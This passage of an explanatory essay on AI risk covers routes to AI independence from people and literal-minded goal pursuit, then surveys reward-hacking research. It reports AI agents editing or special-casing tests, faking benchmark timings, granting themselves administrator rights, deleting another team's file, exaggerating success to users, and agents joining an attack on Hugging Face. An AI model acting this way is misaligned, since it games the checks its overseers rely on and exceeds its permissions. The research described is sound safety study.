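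The incidents of 2026 partly support both of them. The message board inside OpenAI shows that a large scheme can run for days before the responsible staff understand it. But Claude Mythos 5 couldn't even get a free phone number, and the invented people in the UK AI Security Institute's test didn't persuade the maintainer. A plan that takes years and passes through dozens of businesses gives people many more chances to become suspicious, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for.

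### Robots may get there first

An AI could also become independent of people through ordinary factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, describes how AI could transform physical production in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves without people, and atomically precise manufacturing comes last. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, goes through the same phases. In this sequence, an industrial base that already runs itself produces nanotechnology, whereas in *AGI Ruin* the AI uses nanotechnology to get such a base.

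Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how quickly factories could reproduce, using US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Building many more factories now would make little sense because there would be no workers for them. If AI could do all human work, including operating robots, the economy could also manufacture its workers and put its output into more machines. Binder finds that physical output would then double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

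He assumes no new science. The robots would be cheap compared with the people they replace. One that costs $30,000 and does the work of a $30-an-hour employee pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks if it runs nonstop. Growth would be slower at first because there are so few robots now. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and another two to double again.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts 2025 production at about 16,000 humanoid robots, doubling every six months. Ten doublings at that rate would take five years and bring production to about 16 million a year. This is a very simple projection, and trends that start from small numbers often slow down. But the only thing it requires that doesn't exist yet is an AI good enough to make the robots useful.

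Another advantage of the industrial route for an AI is that it wouldn't need to hide. Investors would gladly pay for factories that run without workers, and Binder thinks competition between countries would make such factories very hard to stop. People might end an AI's dependence on humans on their own initiative, for ordinary commercial reasons. Whether that is dangerous would depend on who or what controls the factories.

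A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* argued for the biological route, pointing out that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days and don't need parts from all over the world. The reader imagined growing huge numbers of small creatures and merging them into larger "biorobots", in the way a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, which would then build ordinary mines and factories. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* accepts fruit flies as proof that physical things can double very fast, but calls them weak evidence about what AI could do, since one can always find a slower comparison.

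The two routes also produce different things. Twenty doublings of algae produce a tonne of algae, which can't replace a broken graphics processor, whereas the economy in Binder's tables includes the chip factories. On present evidence, robots therefore look like the more likely route, even though a robot factory will never double in a day. Biology would overtake them only if a person or an AI solved the design problem that Drexler and Smalley were arguing about.

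### What has AI achieved in biology so far?

The nearest thing to an AI-designed organism that reproduces is the *xenobot*, a clump of frog cells about half a millimetre across that swims by beating tiny hairs. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that xenobots push loose cells in their dish into piles, and that within about five days the larger piles become new clumps that also swim. The process normally stopped after one or two generations. The researchers then used a program to test many body shapes in simulation. With the C shape it selected, the process lasted for up to four generations.

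The program contributed a shape, while people provided frog embryos, made the first C-shaped clumps, and delivered fresh loose cells for every generation. An alga makes new cells using light and simple chemicals, but a xenobot only gathers cells it has been given. Xenobots build nothing except more xenobots, and they stop when people no longer supply cells.

AI has done much more impressive work on genes. In 2025, Samuel King and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute published *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. They used models that learn from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text, and had them write whole genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. The researchers made and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked.

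Sixteen successes in 300 is remarkable for a whole genome, but it still took trial and error. About 95% of the designs failed, and the researchers needed a laboratory to find out which. They had also started from a well-studied natural virus, and a virus can't copy itself without the ribosomes, energy and raw materials of the bacterium it infects. These genomes are also tiny, with a little over 5,000 letters of DNA. The simplest stripped-down cell that biologists have made has about half a million, and even the smallest known algae have more than ten million. Writing a working genome for a new alga would be far harder, and the alga would then have to do something useful for a machine.

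AI systems have directed laboratory experiments for longer than most people realise. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* mentions a robot called Adam that formed its own hypotheses about yeast, tested them and assessed the results. More recent systems can do this on a much larger scale. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to lower the cost of making a protein using machinery from broken-up cells. Over six rounds, the model chose more than 36,000 mixtures to test, using the results of each round to plan the next. It reduced the cost of production by 40%.

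This is the strongest evidence for Kokotajlo's side of the argument about hands, because an AI planned experiments while machines carried out most of the work. It also fits the supplement's point about running many tests at once. But GPT-5 still relied on tens of thousands of experiments to improve an existing process. People had chosen the protein and the target, built the laboratory, and prepared and loaded its supplies.

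Such a laboratory could remove some of the delay that titotal describes, and is probably the development that should most change the minds of people who found his dilemma convincing in 2023. The theoretical half of the work has also become faster. In 2023, titotal said that AI mostly helped him with programming and bureaucratic forms, but in August 2026 Binder wrote that AI systems had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. But the laboratory can't make its own pipettes, repair its own robots or generate its own electricity. It depends on the human economy for these, as do the servers that run GPT-5.

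## Why would a capable system take a command too literally?

The usual answer is that a machine pursues the purpose its makers gave it, which may not be the one they had in mind. Norbert Wiener gave an early version of this answer in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He was an MIT mathematician who had written *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in living things and machines. He wrote that if we use a machine we can't easily interrupt, "the purpose put into the machine" needs to be the one we actually want.

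### Two hundred pounds

Wiener thought that old stories about magic had already described the problem. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man gets a talisman that grants three wishes, and he asks for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 as consolation. The man got the sum he asked for, but it hadn't occurred to him to specify how the money should reach him.

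Wiener also mentions the fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* who frees a genie and finds that it has sworn to kill him. This story fits less well because the genie is hostile and doesn't misread a command.

His examples from industry and war are more relevant. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that decides when to launch missiles would have to learn from war games, because it can't practise on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may achieve a win under those rules at the cost of the country's survival.

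Wiener was mainly worried about machines that learn. After 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers programs could already beat the people who wrote them, so he rejected the common view that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. He also worried that such machines would work so fast that people might understand what they were doing only long after they had finished. A slow machine that takes commands too literally is mostly a nuisance, because someone can stop it.

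### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. It has no mind and doesn't understand English.

Your mother is in a burning building, and you can't go in because you use a wheelchair. You show the device a photograph of her and set it to make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, far from the centre.

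The device also has a regret button, and it avoids futures in which you press that button. As you reach for the button, a burning beam falls and kills you. The safety feature fails in the same way as the wish, since killing you also prevents you from pressing the button.

You could add a rule against explosions, but then your mother might fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky argues that adding rules can't fix the wish, because any outcome can be reached in more ways than you can think of. Besides wanting your mother outside and alive, you care about her health and her state of mind, and to some extent about the dog that might die fetching help.

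He states the point in terms of *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reproduce something. He says a description of all the judgments you would make about possible outcomes would be finite but not short. "Get her out of the building" is very short, so it leaves out almost all of those judgments.

People miss this because they don't consider plans they would find appalling. Yudkowsky gives an example from biology. Some early biologists expected that if evolution favoured groups with small populations, animals would evolve to have fewer young. They had considered only the solutions they would have chosen themselves. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism. Evolution has no mind, so a misunderstanding can't explain that result.

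Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". This seems too strong as a rule for ordinary tasks, and he makes an exception for genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. A commenter on his essay suggests another limit with the example of a wish for a long life, where the genie must choose between 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance. The genie might choose the one you like less, but you would hardly mind. Turning you into a fungal colony would be far worse, but almost anyone could have told the genie you wouldn't want that. The worst mistakes are often the easiest to foresee for someone who knows people reasonably well. The Outcome Pump has no knowledge of people, so the story isn't evidence of what a machine with that knowledge would do.

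### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to clear the inbox before lunch and returns to find that the assistant has deleted every message. There are at least three possible explanations.

- **Misunderstanding:** the assistant thought the manager wanted the messages gone.
- **Indifference:** the assistant knew that the manager wanted replies, but didn't care and wanted to go to lunch.
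- **A wrong measure in training:** the assistant's last employer paid a bonus for every empty inbox, and deleting messages became a habit.

The manager sees the same empty inbox in each case, but each case needs a different remedy. More explanation helps if the assistant misunderstood, but it does nothing if the assistant already knew what the manager meant, and it may not do much if the assistant has a bad habit.

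The explanations can also overlap, because a wrong measure is a cause, while misunderstanding and indifference describe the assistant's current state. For example, an assistant who spent years earning bonuses for empty inboxes may know exactly what the new manager wants and still not care.

Misunderstanding is the easiest of these to test for, because you can ask the assistant what you wanted, but the hardest to rule out by careful wording. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, retell a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told yes, and can't find it. The water is in the cells of the eggplant. No one can list every exception in advance, so people rely on context and what they know about one another, and ask when they aren't sure. Schneier and Raghavan want a standard measure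 of how literally AI systems take requests, but they warn that a system could get a perfect score by constantly asking the user questions and never doing the job.

They also describe a system that understands what you asked for but ignores everything you would have taken for granted about how to get it. If you ask it to book a flight that has sold out, it breaks into the airline's booking database and forces a reservation. In this case, literal interpretation overlaps with hacking for resources.

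### A thousand closed tickets

A wrong measure can cause trouble even when everyone means well. Suppose a company scores its automated system by the number of customer support tickets it closes. The system can raise its score by answering tickets properly or by closing them unread.

| Method | Tickets closed per hour (the score) | Problems solved per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Answering properly | 10 | 9 |
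| Closing tickets unread | 1,000 | 0 |
| Sending an empty reply, then closing | 1,000 | 0 |

A system that chooses by score will close tickets unread, because its score will be a hundred times as high. The number of problems solved doesn't affect the choice, since it isn't part of the score. This assumes a long queue. If only 80 tickets arrived in an eight-hour day, the system could close them all by evening with either method, so the score would give it no reason to prefer one.

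The company notices and adds a rule that every ticket must get a reply, so the system sends each customer "Thank you for contacting us" before closing the ticket. If an automatic message takes no extra time, the system still scores 1,000 without solving any problems. The company could require the reply to mention the customer's problem, but the system could then copy a sentence from the customer's message. As with the burning building, each rule blocks one method but doesn't change the system's goal.

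A penalty works better because it changes the score. Suppose half of the customers with unsolved problems complain, and each complaint subtracts one point. Closing tickets unread now earns 500 points an hour, still far more than the 9.5 for proper work. If each complaint subtracts two points, proper work scores higher, earning 9 points an hour while closing tickets unread earns nothing. But the system can now raise its score by preventing complaints. If it can make the complaint form harder to find, so that only 40% of those customers complain, closing tickets unread again scores higher, at 200 points an hour.

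The measure may have looked sensible when the company chose it. A system that can only write replies one at a time, and can't close a ticket without a real answer, has to solve problems to earn points. As it gets faster, it closes more tickets and solves more problems. This changes only when the system finds a way to close tickets in bulk without solving the problems. Economists and AI researchers call this Goodhart's law, which Schneier and Raghavan summarise as saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. It also explains why a more capable system can behave worse than a weaker one judged by the same measure.

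The system described so far works out which method earns the higher score. A system *trained* on the score might instead close tickets unread out of habit, like the system that grabs computing power without working out what the power is for, and it might continue even if the company stopped counting closed tickets. Customers would be equally badly off either way, but a new score would immediately change the behaviour of the system that calculates, while the one with the habit would need more training.

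### Wouldn't a clever machine see that this is absurd?

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought that the best-known stories about literal-minded machines contradict themselves. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he discusses the machine from MIRI's FAQ that makes people happy by rewiring their brains so that they enjoy sitting in jars. We would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, so Loosemore asks why we should call a machine superintelligent when it proposes the same thing.

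Bill Hibbard had made a similar objection in 2006, in a debate with Yudkowsky about a machine that learns to recognise human happiness from pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky suggested that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine able to control the galaxy could tell a smiley face from a human face.

Loosemore's main argument is that an intelligent machine would know its reasoning sometimes goes wrong, because its concepts have fuzzy edges, its probabilities can be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short. He says the story works only if the machine replies "I don't care" when its programmers tell it that the plan with the jars is a perfect example of a design error. He calls the assumption behind this reply the *Doctrine of Logical Infallibility*, under which the machine treats its conclusions as final despite knowing that it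 makes mistakes. He sees the same doctrine in the "literalness" of the early FAQ and the Golem Genie.

Loosemore proposes that designers include *checking code*, which compares each plan with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea but doubted that it would be enough, because a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do best by rewiring the programmers. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check before it acts would rewire them before checking. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, adds that Yudkowsky's machine goes wrong only because it puts efficiency above everything else, and that designers could easily give efficiency a lower priority.

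They seem to be discussing two different rules. The rewiring would break a rule that requires the machine to get permission before each action, but it would be an excellent way to follow a rule that tells the machine to obtain as much approval as possible. Loosemore is right that the permission rule is safer, though someone still has to define permission to exclude, for example, permission obtained by asking a misleading question.

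The argument from error is weaker, because being wrong about a fact is different from having a goal that other people dislike. Suppose the support system's goal is to close tickets, and it knows that it makes mistakes. It then has a reason to double-check that the tickets count as closed, but no reason to read them. If its programmers explain that they wanted to help customers, it learns what they intended, but that alone doesn't change its goal.

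Loosemore also predicts that a badly designed logical machine would notice its own contradiction and rebuild itself into a safer system. In that system, many weak constraints would influence every decision, as he thinks happens in the human brain, so no single formula could take over. This design was a better guess about later AI than the Golem Genie was. Language models have no explicit list of goals and are very sensitive to context. But developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, so a faulty measure can still affect what they learn.

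### The genie knows

In *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013), Rob Bensinger of MIRI had already responded to an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. He argued, in effect, that the machine could reply "I don't care" without contradicting itself.

Bensinger argues that programmers have to write a machine's goal at the start, when neither they nor the machine fully understand what people value. The machine may later come to understand this better than anyone, but it will use that understanding to serve the goal it already has. Programmers could add an instruction to replace that goal with a better one once the machine knows enough, but they would have to write that instruction in code too, and any mistake in how they describe "better" would become part of the goal. Matthew Barnett quotes this passage at length in a later critique of MIRI, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification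 argument* (2023).

A research agenda that MIRI published in 2017, which Barnett also quotes, gives an example of knowing without caring. Evolution made sex pleasant because sex leads to children. People who learn this don't start to find contraception abhorrent, because understanding the process that made them doesn't change what they want.

Bensinger's reply refutes the claim that a system will do what people mean as long as it understands them. It shows that a system could understand what people mean and be indifferent to it, but not that this is likely. It also describes a programmer writing the goal in code long before the machine can understand a sentence, which isn't how companies developed language models.

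Loosemore could fairly say that MIRI had invited his version of the argument. The FAQ passage he quotes describes a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity". If the designers had succeeded, the jars would be very hard to explain. The version MIRI now hosts has "superficially benevolent motivations" instead. That wording fits Bensinger's argument much better, because a superficially benevolent machine may never have had the goal its designers intended.

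### What language models changed

By 2023, people could give a machine instructions in plain English and usually get what they meant. Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 generally followed the intention behind an instruction and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He argued that Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues should therefore conclude that AI was somewhat easier to make safe than they had thought.

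Barnett distinguishes between a machine understanding what people value, people specifying those values, and a machine caring about them. Specifying values means having a function that takes any outcome and rates how good it is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would. A machine could understand our values without giving us this function, because it might lie about them or keep quiet. Barnett's claim is about specifying values. GPT-4 identifies bad outcomes when asked, so he thinks developers could soon use a model like it as the function.

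Barnett accepts that this doesn't make a machine care. But he says MIRI used to present specifying a goal as a hard problem in its own right, and he has some good evidence. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI, and explained that the broom's goal left out many other things Mickey cared about. Barnett predicted that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron.

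Another essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, written partly in response to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, notes that developers first train today's models on vast amounts of human writing. The models therefore learn what words like "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean very early, before developers finish shaping their behaviour, whereas Bensinger's machine learned this only after its goal was fixed. The essay acknowledges that a model could still know what the words mean without being motivated by them.

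### Who is attacking which claim?

Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's essay that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to model reality accurately. In May 2024 he added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as a claim that machines would struggle to understand human values. He pointed out that the story's Outcome Pump isn't an AI. The story is about how complicated our values are, and so about how much a machine's goals have to include.

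Soares gave a similar answer, which Barnett quotes. He remembered people at the time assuming that an AI could work out what humans value by reading Wikipedia and observing some of them, and thinking that the difficult part was making it care. He conceded that one possible argument doesn't apply to language models, namely that humanity would be completely foreign to a machine developed with little exposure to it. Another of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted that neither of them had expected AI to get so good at language so early.

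Much of the quarrel comes from people attacking claims that their opponents don't quite hold.

| Writer | Claim under attack | Does the other side hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loosemore | A machine that sincerely wanted people to be happy could decide to put them in jars | The FAQ's wording suggested it, but Bensinger defends a different claim |
| Bensinger | A machine that understands what we want will do it | Not exactly: Loosemore relies on logical consistency and says he needn't assume shared values |
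| Barnett | It is very hard to specify what people want in a form that a machine can use | MIRI did in several older texts, as Barnett reads them |
| Yudkowsky | MIRI predicted that a superintelligence wouldn't understand human values | Some critics do, but Barnett explicitly rejects it |

Barnett seems right that the broom is a poor picture of a language model, and that MIRI's older writing made it sound like a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that this doesn't solve the problem of getting a model to care about what people want. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, so more understanding wouldn't have stopped them.

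In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a page of brief posts, Barnett is also more optimistic that models will care about human morality. He thinks it's conceivable that GPT-4 predicts human morality without being moved by it, but finds it more plausible that good behaviour carries over from training to new situations, as it does in people. Good behaviour in conversation can't settle this, because a model that cared would give much the same answers as one that had only learned to give good answers.

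### Is human-level judgement good enough?

Barnett expects some readers to object that a function only as good as an ordinary person's judgement isn't good enough. He thinks this sets a higher standard than MIRI's essays originally did, but the support desk example shows why the objection still matters.

Suppose the company has a language model read every exchange and award a point only if the customer's problem is solved. Closing tickets unread now earns nothing, and proper work earns 9 points an hour. This is an improvement, and nobody had to define "solved."

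But suppose the judge wrongly accepts one empty reply in 50. A thousand empty replies an hour then earn 20 points, more than twice as much as proper work. Proper work scores higher only if the judge wrongly accepts fewer than about 9 in 1,000. An error rate of one in 50 might be good for a human supervisor, who doesn't have to judge a thousand attempts an hour from someone who benefits from every mistake.

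If the mistakes are random, the company can fix this with a small penalty. At a tenth of a point for each rejected reply, the 980 rejections subtract 98 points, so sending empty replies loses points overall. The penalty doesn't help if the system finds wording that fools the judge every time, because then nothing is rejected and the score goes back to 1,000. Yudkowsky's smiley faces illustrate the same problem. A program that had learned from a million photographs might classify every ordinary face correctly and still accept some strange object that nobody thought to include, and a powerful machine would be searching for such objects.

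Barnett would probably answer that judging work is usually easier than producing it, so a good judge can keep up with a good worker. That is plausible when both are about equally capable and the judge can see everything that matters, but less reassuring when the worker is much more capable, which is the case Yudkowsky has been writing about all along.

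## Do current systems do what was said instead of what was meant?

Sometimes they do. But in most published tests, the models that went wrong violated both the wording and the purpose of their instructions, usually because that was the way to pass an automatic check.

In 2016, OpenAI described a boat-racing agent that circled for points and never finished the race. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to go, so it couldn't have known it was doing anything wrong. Language models, by contrast, can read their instructions and mostly understand them. When one of them defeats the purpose of a task, it may have followed the words too closely, or it may have understood the instructions and pursued the score anyway.

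### The post that "must read" noon

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in describes an earlier episode from training. An agent had to publish a post on a social media site running on a local machine. It was also told that, after saving, the post's updated time "must read" noon on 22 April 2025.

The interface had no way to set the time. A human assistant would probably have reported this and stopped. The agent searched its environment and eventually found that its web browser was running with administrator rights. It used those rights to make itself an administrator of the machine, then changed the time on the post.

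"Must read" specifies a result without limiting the means, like the wish for £200 in Wiener's example, and the agent produced that result. Whoever wrote the task presumably expected the site to have a control for the time and didn't think to forbid taking over the machine.

The agent then received a positive reward, which reinforced everything it had done, including the search for a way around the limits. In an invented example, 97 of 100 agents report that the time can't be set and score nothing, while three take over the machine and score a point each. Training then makes the model more likely to act like the three and less likely to give the honest answer.

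OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that this kind of probing had increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The increase is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because other things also change as a model trains.

It's hard to tell whether this agent was too literal or was pursuing the score, because both would lead to the same behavior. Another episode from training is easier to interpret. An agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original program, though it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It found a flaw that let it reach the original program, copied that program into its answer, and earned the reward. This broke an explicit condition of the task, so an overly literal reading of the instructions can't explain it.

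### Tests that contradict the instructions

The two explanations predict different behavior when the instructions require one thing and the score rewards another. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates hundreds of such conflicts by altering programming problems from two established benchmarks. Each problem has a written description and tests that check the program. If the description requires a function to turn 2 into 4, the altered test might require 5. In another version, one test requires 4 and a second requires 5.

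The researchers told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A correct program always fails the tests, so an agent can pass only by breaking the specification. The agents could see and edit the tests, and they had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each failure.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks that came from real software projects and had one value altered. It passed only 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems altered in the same way. When the tests for the software projects contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%.

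Some agents edited the tests. Others left the tests alone and wrote a program that recognised the tested input and gave the wrong answer the test required. A few programs counted how often they had run, so that they could answer the same question with 4 the first time and 5 the second. Zhong and colleagues find these workarounds especially worrying because they technically comply with the rule against changing tests.

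On the contradictory software tasks, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, which is plain disobedience. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including the workarounds. The workarounds look more like exploiting a loophole, but they aren't literal obedience either, because the agents were also told to stop and explain.

### How much does the wording matter?

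A system that took commands too literally should respond strongly to changes in their wording, and GPT-5 did so on the short problems. Zhong and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions on problems with contradictory tests. In the loosest version, they told the model to implement the function according to the specification and to "pass all tests". The next version omitted that last phrase. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with both versions, so an overly literal reading of the phrase can't be the main cause of the cheating.

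The strictest prompt told the models to stop if a test was flawed and not to write code to get around it. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from as high as 92% to 1%, while o3 still cheated 33% of the time. One interpretation is that GPT-5 used any method the prompt didn't rule out. A more charitable one is that tests are also evidence of what a programmer wants, and the looser prompts didn't make clear whether the tests took priority. Careful wording helped much less on the larger software projects, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one.

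METR had found even less effect when it tested o3 on a task that involved speeding up a training script. METR added different sentences to the prompt, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to reward hack. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, reprints the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to reward hack |
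|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| Medical researchers will use the result, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Each run counts for five percentage points, so the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. If o3 had been taking its instructions too literally, "please do not cheat" should have made it stop.

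A single sentence can also trigger the behaviour without asking for it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used problems from ImpossibleBench and explicitly forbade every agent from altering the tests or writing special code for the tested inputs. An agent that couldn't complete the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. Only 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, broke the rule when working alone.

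Vaid then told some agents that the system would label their code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the 68 agents told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't. The first group worked alone and the second in teams, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the low rate in the earlier experiment suggests that working alone wasn't the cause. The added sentence only described how to get a pass, so it contained no command for an agent to misread.

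### Do the models know that nobody wants this?

In one of METR's tests, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The model found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it as its own, and disabled part of the timing so that it appeared to finish almost instantly. METR asked the model ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

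On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating did match the user's intentions. METR also thinks a model may treat some tests as a game in which finding unconventional solutions is part of the challenge. Asking o3 whether its plan matches the user's intentions also hints that something may be wrong, so it would help to know how often o3 gives the same answer about an honest plan.

Newer models have been less forthcoming about cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers capture-the-flag exercises in which agents had to stay within set limits. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

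AISI thinks some of the agents may have misunderstood the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. In many other runs the reasoning didn't mention cheating, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that an agent misread its instructions.

### How cheating spreads between agents

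Most of these tests involve one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether they learn to cheat from one another. In many of the experiments, each agent could open a shared file containing its teammates' code from the previous round, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

In the first team experiment, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file, with 78 agents in each condition.

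| OpenAI model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Vaid offers two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, much as people litter more where others already have. Or the file may simply show agents a method that works. Honest code can't show them one, because it always fails a test on these problems.

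There is evidence for both. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%, even though the code was the same. But 68% is still a lot, and in another experiment, removing the labels altogether made little difference (74 of 84 agents copied the cheat without them, compared with 81 of 84 with them). Vaid also had an AI reviewer check the code. It rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file cheated themselves.

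Misunderstanding seems to have played some part too. When the file included a note that the test was faulty, GPT-4.1 copied the cheat 44% of the time, down from 86% without it. Some of its agents may have taken the test as a better guide to the program's intended behavior than the description. GPT-5.6 Luna still copied the cheat 81% of the time after reading the note.

The cheating carried over to a new problem if the agent stayed in the same conversation. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%. The models' weights never changed, so whatever the agents had picked up was in the text they were reading.

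Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent in each network that cheated from the start. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when nobody posted warnings. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating can therefore spread quickly, but a small change in the task may prevent it from starting.

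Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated when shown a cheat that had been accepted. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It was the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, and Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### How common is it?

Rates of reward hacking vary so much between tests that no single figure is very informative. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of software tasks. On another set, where the model could see the entire scoring program, it was more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 did it in every run. METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, and pays more for better scores, but it knows of only one person who cheated in the same way.

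In AISI's hacking exercises, the rates of attempted cheating were closer together. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI found that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, with 475 runs for each model. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more.

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models on ordinary tasks and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* gives more of the rates and describes the method in more detail.

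| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences could be. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The low rates for the newest OpenAI models show that capable agents can avoid frequent cheating, at least on tasks like these.

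Gray Swan counts several kinds of conduct as reward hacking, including tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. Faisal gives an example of the second kind, in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This is close to the golem with the dish. The agent did free up space, but a request to make room in shared storage doesn't mean deleting files that other people are using.

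There is less evidence about everyday use. Rogero cites the research group Transluce, which studied real conversations between programmers and coding agents. Transluce found that the agents often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and it classed nearly 2% of the conversations as severe cases.

### Literal reading or pursuit of a score?

A useful check is whether the agent's conduct satisfied the words of its instructions. If it broke them, literal interpretation is a poor explanation.

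| Case | Did the conduct fit the words? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed timestamp | Yes | Literal reading, pursuit of the score, or both |
| Deleted shared file | Yes, as far as freeing up space | Probably literal reading |
| Copied software library | No, the agent was supposed to work without the original | Pursuit of the score |
| o3 after "please do not cheat" | No | Pursuit of the score |
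| ImpossibleBench | No, under the strict instructions | Pursuit of the score |
| Vaid's agents | No, every agent had a rule against it | Pursuit of the score, helped by imitation |

"Pursuit of the score" includes cheating out of habit. METR points out that its tests gave o3 no reward, so o3 probably picked up the habit in training.

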